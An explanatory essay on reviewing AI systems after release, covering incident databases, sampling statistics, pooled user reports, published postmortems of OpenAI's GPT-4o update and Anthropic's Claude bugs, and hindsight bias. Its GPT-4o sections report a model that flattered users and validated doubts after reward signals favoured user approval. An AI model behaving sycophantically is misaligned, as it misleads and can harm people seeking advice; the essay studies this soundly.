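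The paper presents an argument but no new measurements, and it does not show how often anyone has drawn a false conclusion from such reports. A contract also would not solve every problem. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating a difference in rare, severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles, far more than 7.14 million.

They warn that information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody recorded it from the start. If the phone company stores only the conversations that end with a transfer to a human, reviewers can't later work out how many customers the assistant helped by itself. If it doesn't store which version of the model gave each answer, they can't compare the versions. Engineers therefore have to decide before release which questions a review should answer, and log the data needed to answer them.

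### What press reports can supply

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection of AI failures. Its steward is the Responsible AI Collaborative (AI Incident Database, *Contact and Follow*). People submit reports, mostly from the media, and editors review them and group those about the same event under one incident number. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1618 (Atherton, 2026).

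The database added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026, compared with the 108 that Atherton (2026) counted in *AI Incident Roundup* for November 2025 to January 2026. This 37% increase doesn't show that AI failures rose by the same amount, because some of the new entries came from editors working through older reporting, and the batch includes a concentrated set of stories from Kosovo. Totals for past years also change, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

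Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Nobody knows what fraction of failures journalists hear about and choose to cover, and the database does not record how much people used the systems. If use doubled each year while the press covered the same fraction of failures, a 50% annual rise in incidents would mean that failures per use fell by a quarter each year.

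The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents and hazards from news reports. It listed about 17,629 of them in September 2026. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news. All AI news is the wrong denominator for judging safety, because the share would fall if newspapers printed more stories about new products.

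Many of the entries don't concern a system's errors. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51% of the incidents in the database as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. The database is still useful to designers because it contains harms they may not have imagined. The phone company's engineers could search it for billing assistants and photographed documents before writing their next test.

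### How many cases are enough?

A company with its own logs can draw a random sample, and the size it needs depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose a behaviour has a prevalence of p, and a reviewer draws n conversations at random. Each conversation has a chance of 1 − p of not containing the behaviour. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one example is therefore

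1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a behaviour occurs in 0.003% of conversations, a reviewer who examines 100,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of catching it, because the chance that none of them contains it is (0.99997)^100,000, or about 0.05.

For other failure rates p, the sample size n comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. A 95% chance of catching a failure at least once requires about 300 conversations if the failure occurs in one out of 100, and about 30,000 if it occurs in one out of 10,000.

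The formula also works in reverse. A reviewer who finds no example of a failure in 100,000 conversations can be 95% confident that its prevalence is below about 0.003%. In a service with two million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 60 failures daily.

All this assumes that the grader, the person or model that labels outputs by a written rule, makes no mistakes. If the grader recognises only 60% of the failures, the chance of catching one in the example falls from 95% to 83%. False alarms matter even more. A grader that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 1,000 will flag about 100 in the sample, which contains perhaps three real failures, so somebody has to check the flagged conversations. Human graders may also change their standards over the months.

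Finding a behaviour is much easier than measuring how often it occurs. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it amounts to five conversations, and sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0006% to 0.005%. To measure a rate of 0.003% to within a fifth of its value, a reviewer would need about 100 examples, and therefore more than three million conversations.

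A review needs records from the period when the relevant cases occur, and a larger sample from another period cannot replace them. Conversations about elections or voting made up 0.51% of US use in that October analysis, but more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). A team that wants to know how its system performs during an election has to include Election Day in its sample, and a phone company should include the days when bills go out.

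### Combining a random sample with a search

Reading 100,000 conversations to find three failures is a poor use of experts' time. Reviewers can find severe cases more efficiently by searching where they expect them, such as among conversations that a model flags as suspicious or those of customers who later complained. But cases found this way can't be used to estimate how often failures occur, and they include few successes. Reviewers can address both problems by drawing random samples from the flagged and the unflagged conversations, then weighting the results by each group's share of the total.

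Suppose the phone company has a million conversations and a model flags 5,000 that may misstate a debt. Reviewers read a random 500 of the flagged conversations and a random 2,000 of the rest.

| | Conversations | Read | Errors found | Estimated errors in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 995,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 102 | 1,995 |

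The estimated error rate is about 0.2%. Dividing the 102 errors by the 2,500 conversations the reviewers read would have given 4.1%, about twenty times too high. If they had read only flagged conversations, they would have missed about half the errors and had no way of knowing it. The estimate for the unflagged group is rough because it rests on two errors, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 120 to 3,600. Reading more unflagged conversations would narrow that range.

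The 100 errors in the flagged group are enough for engineers to look for common causes. The 1,998 unflagged conversations without a misstated debt show which kinds of question the assistant handles well. The review should also include severe cases that come to light through complaints or the press, but reviewers should list them separately. They can't weight these cases, because nobody knows how likely each one was to reach them.

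### Testing pooled reports for an excess

People outside the company usually can't draw a random sample, and reports may be all they have. Dai, Raji and their co-authors propose a way to make better use of reports, called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by one system report their bad experiences with it, an administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action, such as returning to an earlier version. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity. A developer can repair the system directly but may ignore or hide the findings. An outsider can use only the reports, and perhaps public pressure or the courts, to get the system repaired, and may run out of money.

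This differs from the AI Incident Database, which covers news events about any AI system, and from Clio, which includes ordinary conversations as well as bad ones. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of a bank's loan applicants but 35% of those who report unfair treatment. They are over-represented by a factor of 35/20, or 1.75.

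Older applicants might be more willing to complain, so the administrator has to assume a limit on how many reports a group files per case of real harm, compared with the average. False reports raise this number, and unreported harms lower it. If older applicants file at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per case of real harm, their risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average.

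A second version of the calculation treats false reports separately. Let h be the share of the group that suffered harm. Let t be the rate at which harmed members report and f the rate at which unharmed members report, both as multiples of the average reporting rate among all users. The group's over-representation is then th + f(1 − h), which rearranges to

h = (over-representation − f) / (t − f).

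If the over-representation is 1.5, f = 1 and t = 2, then h is 0.5, so half the group suffered harm. An administrator cannot get t and f from the reports alone and has to assume them or investigate, for instance by verifying some of the reports.

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who checks after each one will eventually see an excess of reports from some group by chance. The test therefore requires stronger evidence than a single check would, and it divides the permitted chance of a false alarm among all the groups it tracks. Dai and colleagues tried it on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With the threshold set at twice a group's expected share, three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 69 reports, which would have been in February or March 2021. The result is encouraging, but the researchers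 already knew which side effect to look for.

One trial of the test used real US mortgage decisions from 2019, with simulated reports from applicants whom lenders had turned down. The test usually identified groups in which financially healthy applicants did face more refusals. It did worse when the simulation made applicants in poor financial health the most likely to report, since many of them had not suffered the harm in question. In that case, at one setting, the fastest version of the test flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 5% above normal.

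Missing reports can also hide a group's higher rate of harm. If a group is harmed at twice the average rate but files half as many reports per case, its share of the reports will match its share of users, and the test will not flag it. So although a flag is a reason to investigate, the lack of one is weak evidence that a group is safe, especially if its members don't know that the scheme exists or find it too much trouble to use. An administrator who can contact users can check for unreported harm by asking a random sample of those who never reported what happened to them.

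## How is the cause of a failure traced after release?

Reports and samples can establish that a system is failing, and often for whom, but they seldom identify the cause. Software companies usually look for it in a postmortem, and the search has five steps:

1. Fix the timeline, from the moment the fault entered the system to the moment it ended.
2. Define the affected group, and find out who escaped.
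3. Reproduce the fault, which means making it happen on demand.
4. Remove or restore one change at a time until the fault disappears or returns.
5. Ask why earlier checks missed it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of their searches for the causes of three failures. The accounts cover OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and declines in the quality of Anthropic's Claude models in the summer of 2025 and of Claude Code, its programming tool, in the spring of 2026. Outsiders who dispute parts of these accounts have had to rely on interviews or on records from their own use.

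### Fixing the timeline

A postmortem checklist by Medrano Llama (2022) has separate entries for when the root cause entered the system, when something triggered it, when the impact began, and when staff detected, escalated, mitigated and resolved the incident. A root cause can enter the system long before anything triggers it. In an example from the SRE MUC Meetup (2023), a gathering of reliability engineers, a bug was in a feature that nobody used, and checks on a small trial release missed it. Then someone enabled the feature by accident, and customers could not order anything for four hours.

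According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become too sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Complaints had started as soon as the update arrived, so it was clear which release was responsible, and staff only had to find which part of it had caused the problem.

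Anthropic's search for a cause in 2025 took much longer. Users began complaining in early August, and the company opened an investigation late that month. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the software and servers that run the models.

| Bug | When it was active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August; first fix on 4 September | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long ones, and got worse answers |
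| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Faulty choice of words | From 25 or 26 August; removed between 4 and 12 September | A shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes returned the wrong ones |

The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's models. On 29 August, engineers changed how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August but did not connect them to such a routine change. Checking the change would not have revealed an error, because the bug had been introduced 24 days earlier.

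Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes from spring 2026. On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. On 26 March it released a change with a bug that made Claude lose its earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. The table shows when each was in force.

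| Dates in 2026 | Lower effort | Lost reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March to 6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 to 9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10 to 15 April | No | No | No |
| 16 to 19 April | No | No | Yes |

Each change affected different people. A programmer who had manually chosen high effort would have noticed nothing until 26 March. One who never left a session idle would have avoided the bug and seen an improvement on 7 April, but one who resumed a session after lunch every day would still have found the assistant forgetful. The complaints therefore had no common starting date or symptom. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation and was at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

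Another plausible explanation was that nothing had changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, where people get used to a tool that once seemed magical and start to notice its flaws. Details in some complaints were evidence against the simplest explanations. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a research manager at Microsoft who had set effort to the maximum for two weeks and still found Claude sloppy and prone to repeating its mistakes. The lost reasoning could have affected him, but the lower default could not, since he had chosen his own effort setting.

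### Defining the affected group

Investigators can narrow down the cause of a fault by comparing the users it affected with those it didn't. In 2026, Anthropic quickly established that the fault had not affected its API, which other companies' programs use to access the same models, so the cause had to lie in the software around the models. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI, also concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models were not the cause. OpenAI had no such comparison group after it released the GPT-4o update to everyone. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

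The routing bug of 2025 affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The affected share of requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Customers of different services could therefore disagree about whether anything was wrong.

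The routing was also what Anthropic calls "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. Suppose 100 people send 100 messages each and 1% of the messages go to the wrong server. If the errors are random, each person gets about one bad answer and may not notice. If the routing is completely sticky, one person gets 100 bad answers and the other 99 people see no problem.

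If a fault is concentrated in one group of responses, that group may point to its origin. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates a harmless example, in which the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins in their metaphors. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time, and the one named "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

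The investigators then examined how OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality. They compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures, and found that the reward for nerdiness was higher for answers with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. But goblins had also become more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Nerdy users had led the investigators to the source of the habit, but a fix limited to those users would have left much of the habit in place.

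### Reproducing the fault

Anyone could reproduce GPT-4o's sycophancy. A user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" got the answer that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*. The bug that made Claude Code forget its reasoning was much harder to reproduce, because it appeared only after a particular sequence of events:

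1. As Claude works, it writes out its reasoning. Claude Code normally sends this back to the model with each new message, so that Claude can see why it made its earlier edits.
2. Anthropic keeps recent conversations in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper. It drops a conversation from the cache after a period without activity, and the next request then has to process everything afresh.
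3. To make resuming cheaper, engineers decided to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour.
4. Because of the bug, the deletion was repeated on every turn for the rest of the session. Each request kept only the most recent block of reasoning.
5. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, that started a new turn, and Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. It carried on with less and less record of why it was doing what it did.
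6. The deletions also made the cached copy useless, so later requests cost more. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

A tester who opens a new session and finishes in ten minutes will never see this bug. Two unrelated experiments made it even harder to find. One, which ran only on the version that Anthropic's own staff used, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version customers had. Failing to reproduce a fault is evidence against it only if the test includes all the conditions the fault needs, and nobody yet knew what those were. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

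The word-choice bug of 2025 was hard to trace for a different reason. It occurred only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, and it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on its small model, Haiku 3.5, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but removed the faulty code from both.

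Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic's internal controls limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the failed exchanges. A tool like Clio, which summarises conversations without anyone reading them, might have revealed a cluster of odd answers, but engineers need the exact text of a failed request to rerun it. In both episodes the company depended on users who volunteered examples. After the 2026 search, Anthropic said that users who had used the feedback command or posted reproducible cases online had made the repairs possible.

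### Changing one thing at a time

When engineers suspect several changes, they can remove them one at a time and measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. Anthropic did this with the system prompt of Claude Code. An instruction added on 16 April told the model to keep text between tool uses to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. It had passed several weeks of internal tests. Engineers then removed lines of the prompt in turn and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

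A drop of 3% is weaker evidence than it may look. If a model solves 80% of tasks, its scores on two random sets of 500 tasks will differ by at least three points about a quarter of the time. Engineers can reduce this noise by giving both versions the same tasks, but trying many lines on many tests makes a chance result more likely. Anthropic did not publish the name or size of the test. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and the company could remove one sentence with little downside even without being certain.

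The GPT-4o failure was difficult to trace because several changes had combined to cause it. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scored answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

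In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the total reward is (1 − w) × main signal + w × users' rating. Suppose the update contains two changes that each raise w by 0.2.

| | w | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either change alone | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
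| Both changes | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Flattery wins over honesty once w exceeds one third. Tests of either change alone would find nothing wrong. An engineer who later removed one change would see honest answers return and might blame that change alone, although removing the other would have worked equally well. When faults are separate, an engineer can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real cause. After Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on 7 April 2026, forgetfulness persisted in sessions with the caching bug, and an observer could have concluded that effort had never mattered.

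OpenAI ended the incident by restoring the whole previous version, which did not show which change was responsible. It called its explanation an "early assessment" of changes that "may have" contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The new signal can't explain all of the sycophancy, because the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying. Comparing the April version with the March version would therefore show only what the April update had added.

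Sometimes a failure is traced to code that engineers removed. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to fix what they believed was the underlying cause, and deleted the workaround as unnecessary. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper error in the shortcut that picks the most probable words, and that error began to affect users.

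### Why earlier checks missed it

Before OpenAI released the April update, its offline evaluations, which run on stored questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of users on the old one. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

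The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it had the same bias as the training. OpenAI had just rewarded the model for answers that users rated highly, and the A/B test measured user ratings, among other things. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that users of the new version were also more likely to return each day. A flattering model could do well on both measures. The testers' unease was the only one of these signals that did not depend on users' approval or on questions written in advance.

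Accounts differ on how much the testers noticed. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal record of the tests. But if the employees are right, the company had a specific warning, which would have been harder to dismiss than a vague impression.

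OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had such a test, and also asks what it would have shown. A poor result would have given the testers a number to weigh against the A/B test, though the company might still have preferred the A/B result, which suggested that users were happier.

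Anthropic's tests in 2025 missed bugs for other reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could write a faulty line of code, notice the error and still pass. The tests were also too noisy. If a model normally passes 80% of 500 single-request tasks, a bug that ruins 0.8% of requests lowers its score by about 0.6 points, but chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 points either way in a typical run. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on such tests and had no clear way to connect the growing complaints to its recent changes.

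The caching bug of 2026 got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and staff use of the product. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that the original reviewers lacked context. However, the test covered only one bug, chosen because it was known to exist, and Anthropic does not say how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised. Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug reached customers.

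### Unforeseen use, a wrong trade-off or a software fault

Failures that look alike to users can have causes of different kinds.

| Kind of cause | How a reviewer recognises it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen use | Users bring a situation, or an amount of it, that the designers had not planned for | Many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice |
| Wrong trade-off | The designers knew of a cost and accepted it, and users minded more than expected | Claude Code answers faster but reasons less |
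| Software fault | The program does something its designers never intended | Claude Code deletes reasoning on every turn instead of once |

The lower effort setting is the clearest trade-off. Some users had waited so long for answers that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default. Those who complained said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and lower it for simple tasks. The length limit also deliberately traded detail for brevity, but in that case the first tests had not shown the downside.

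The GPT-4o update belongs in more than one row. The sycophancy came from training, but it became more dangerous as more people asked the model for personal advice, a change OpenAI counted among its biggest lessons. Flattery that is only a nuisance when someone asks about a café can seriously harm someone who is thinking of stopping their medication. OpenAI also made a judgement about which evidence to trust when it released the update despite the testers' doubts.

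OpenAI may also have foreseen this use. In 2020, its staff studied Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial friends, and some were alarmed at how much vulnerable people relied on it. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This is evidence that people at the company had thought of the situation, but not that they expected it to become so common in ChatGPT. Their error may have been to underestimate how often it would happen.

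### What outsiders dispute

The second of OpenAI's two explanations was much fuller than the first. Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials of US government agencies, is more critical. It notes that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its account, and asks who approved the release, what score the update needed to pass, and what internal documents show about whether OpenAI already knew of the risk. The brief also lists safety staff departures and a reported cut in safety testing time during the preceding year. These could help explain why nobody had added a sycophancy test, but the brief has no direct evidence of a connection.

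Critics of Anthropic's 2026 account objected first to its timing. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) notes that the explanation came seven weeks after the first change. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some users felt "gaslit" and that the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Many suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. The company acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied degrading its models on purpose. Lower effort uses less computing power whether or not that was the aim, so the timeline cannot show why Anthropic made the change.

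The size of the decline is also uncertain. Nolan cites a security firm's chief executive who measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan also cites another firm, Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52% of its test tasks. But Veracode's figures for two earlier Claude models were 51% and 50%, so they show almost no difference, and they compare one model with another rather than one month with another.

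Others named possible causes that the postmortem does not discuss. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints that Claude Code hands tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect. Users can see this only in detailed logs. An analysis of Claude Code, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, raises a more serious problem for the postmortem's explanation. As Nolan describes it, Claude had begun to read fewer files before editing, make more mistakes and need more correction. The shift began in late February, before the earliest of Anthropic's three changes.

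Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to the analysis online as bcherny. He said that the tool had stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so anyone who studied saved transcripts could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also mentioned the lower effort setting and a 9 February change that let the model decide how long to think, but not the caching bug. Hidden reasoning would not explain why Claude read fewer files. The February change might, since it came early enough, but Anthropic's postmortem does not mention it, and outsiders cannot tell whether it did any harm without the company's records.

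## How does knowing the outcome distort a review, and why study successes?

The engineers who traced these failures already knew that something had gone wrong, which helps when looking for a bug. But knowing the outcome makes it harder for a reviewer to judge whether the people who approved a release should have known better, because she has to imagine not knowing how it turned out. Psychologists have measured how badly people do this, mostly with stories about wars and surgery rather than software.

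### What people think they would have foreseen

Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard experiments on hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a description of an unfamiliar event, about 150 words long, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One such event was a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had occurred. The outcome was different for each group, so three of the four were told something false.

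| Outcome | Estimate by students told no outcome | Estimate by students told that this outcome occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons using four events, and the estimate was higher in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students who believed the Gurkhas had won did.

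Raising an estimate after learning the outcome isn't always a mistake. Someone who knows little about colonial wars may learn from a Gurkha victory that mountain fighters were stronger than she had thought. So Fischhoff told 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. Another 94 students guessed the answers of students who did not know the outcome, and those who had been told an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

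People also misremember their own forecasts. In a related study, volunteers predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, if they believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

*Hindsight Bias* (2012) counts more than 800 papers on the effect, but direct repetitions of the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, which may share the same data. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. A reviewer therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed ten points from her estimate.

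### Same decision, different marks

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better when it turned out well, even when the person rating it knows the odds the decision-maker faced. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a set of medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but their ratings showed the bias too.

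In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was larger, with averages of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. No group rated the decision without being told an outcome, so the study can't show how much of the gap is undeserved praise and how much is undeserved blame.

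Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the decision-maker could not have had private information. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the choice scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. In another experiment, students learned whether a classmate had won or lost when drawing cards for both of them, first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. A company may be making the same mistake when it gives its next big launch to the manager whose last one went well.

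Outcomes can still be useful evidence when a judge cannot see what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is then a reasonable first sign of a bad decision. Outsiders could therefore fairly treat the GPT-4o failure as a reason to ask what OpenAI had known. If they obtained the full records, they would have to judge the decision on those instead.

### A warning before a launch

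In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to this research, Fischhoff traces his interest partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on the attack on Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Critics blamed the navy's commander for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack.

The same thing can happen with a software release. In an invented example, a company has made 1,000 releases, of which 10 failed. Before some of them, a tester wrote that the new version felt wrong.

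| | Failed | Uneventful | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester's warning | 9 | 90 | 99 | 9.1% |
| No warning | 1 | 900 | 901 | 0.1% |
| All releases | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

Of the 99 releases with the warning, only 9 failed, or about 9%. A reviewer who reads only the files on the ten failures will find the warning in nine of them and may decide that anyone who ignored it was reckless. That reviewer has confused the chance of a warning given a failure, which is 90%, with the chance of a failure given a warning. The warning still deserved attention, because releases with it failed about 80 times as often as releases without it.

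These counts depend on what qualifies as a warning. After a failure, a vague remark can look like a precise prediction. The company should define a warning before counting, then have someone who doesn't know which releases failed apply the definition to all 1,000 files. Similarly, to judge how much weight the GPT-4o testers' unease deserved, a reviewer would need to know how often testers had expressed similar unease about releases that went well.

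### Three questions that reviews merge

*Behind Human Error* is a report on accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. In it, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) distinguish a bad outcome from a defect in the process that led to it. They stress that the two are only loosely connected, since good decisions can end badly and poor ones can end well. They cite a study in which anaesthetists rated identical care as substandard more often when the patient had come to harm. A review of a launch has to answer three questions separately:

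- Was the outcome bad?
- Was the decision poor, given what people knew at the time?
- Could a better process have told them more?

Records of use can answer the question about the outcome, but to judge the decision, a reviewer also needs to know the stakes. Suppose that delaying a release for repairs costs $50,000 and always prevents a failure. If a failure costs $300,000, releasing despite the warning has an expected cost of 9/99 × $300,000, or about $27,000, so it was the better choice even in the nine cases that failed. If a failure costs $5 million, the expected cost is about $455,000, so releasing was a poor choice even in the 90 cases that went well. Releasing is the better choice only when a failure costs less than 11 times as much as the delay.

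A sound decision could still have come from a poor process. Suppose a further test would have cost $2,000 per release, and that among the 99 releases with a warning it would have flagged 8 of the 9 that failed in use and 9 of the 90 that did not. A flagged release would have had a 47% chance of failing in use (8 of 17), and a release that passed the test a 1.2% chance (1 of 82). With failures at $300,000, delaying only the 17 flagged releases would have cut the expected cost per release from about $27,000 to $14,000, including the price of the test. The manager made a poor decision if the test existed and she did not order it. If nobody had written it, she chose reasonably on the evidence she had, and the company should write the test.

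Woods and colleagues observe that in critical incidents, people usually had physical access to all the data that mattered in hindsight, but did not find and interpret the right data at the right time. An investigator therefore has to do more than check whether the data was available. They also have to reconstruct what else was competing for people's attention and explain why their choice made sense to them.

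### Remedies and the evidence for them

Warning reviewers about hindsight bias does not work. Woods and colleagues concluded this in 1994, and *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) still finds that warnings have no discernible effect. In the experiments Woods and colleagues reviewed, the most successful method was to have people explain how each of the other possible outcomes could have happened, or list reasons for and against each. A team reviewing a failed update could write a plausible account of how it might have gone well, using only facts from before the release.

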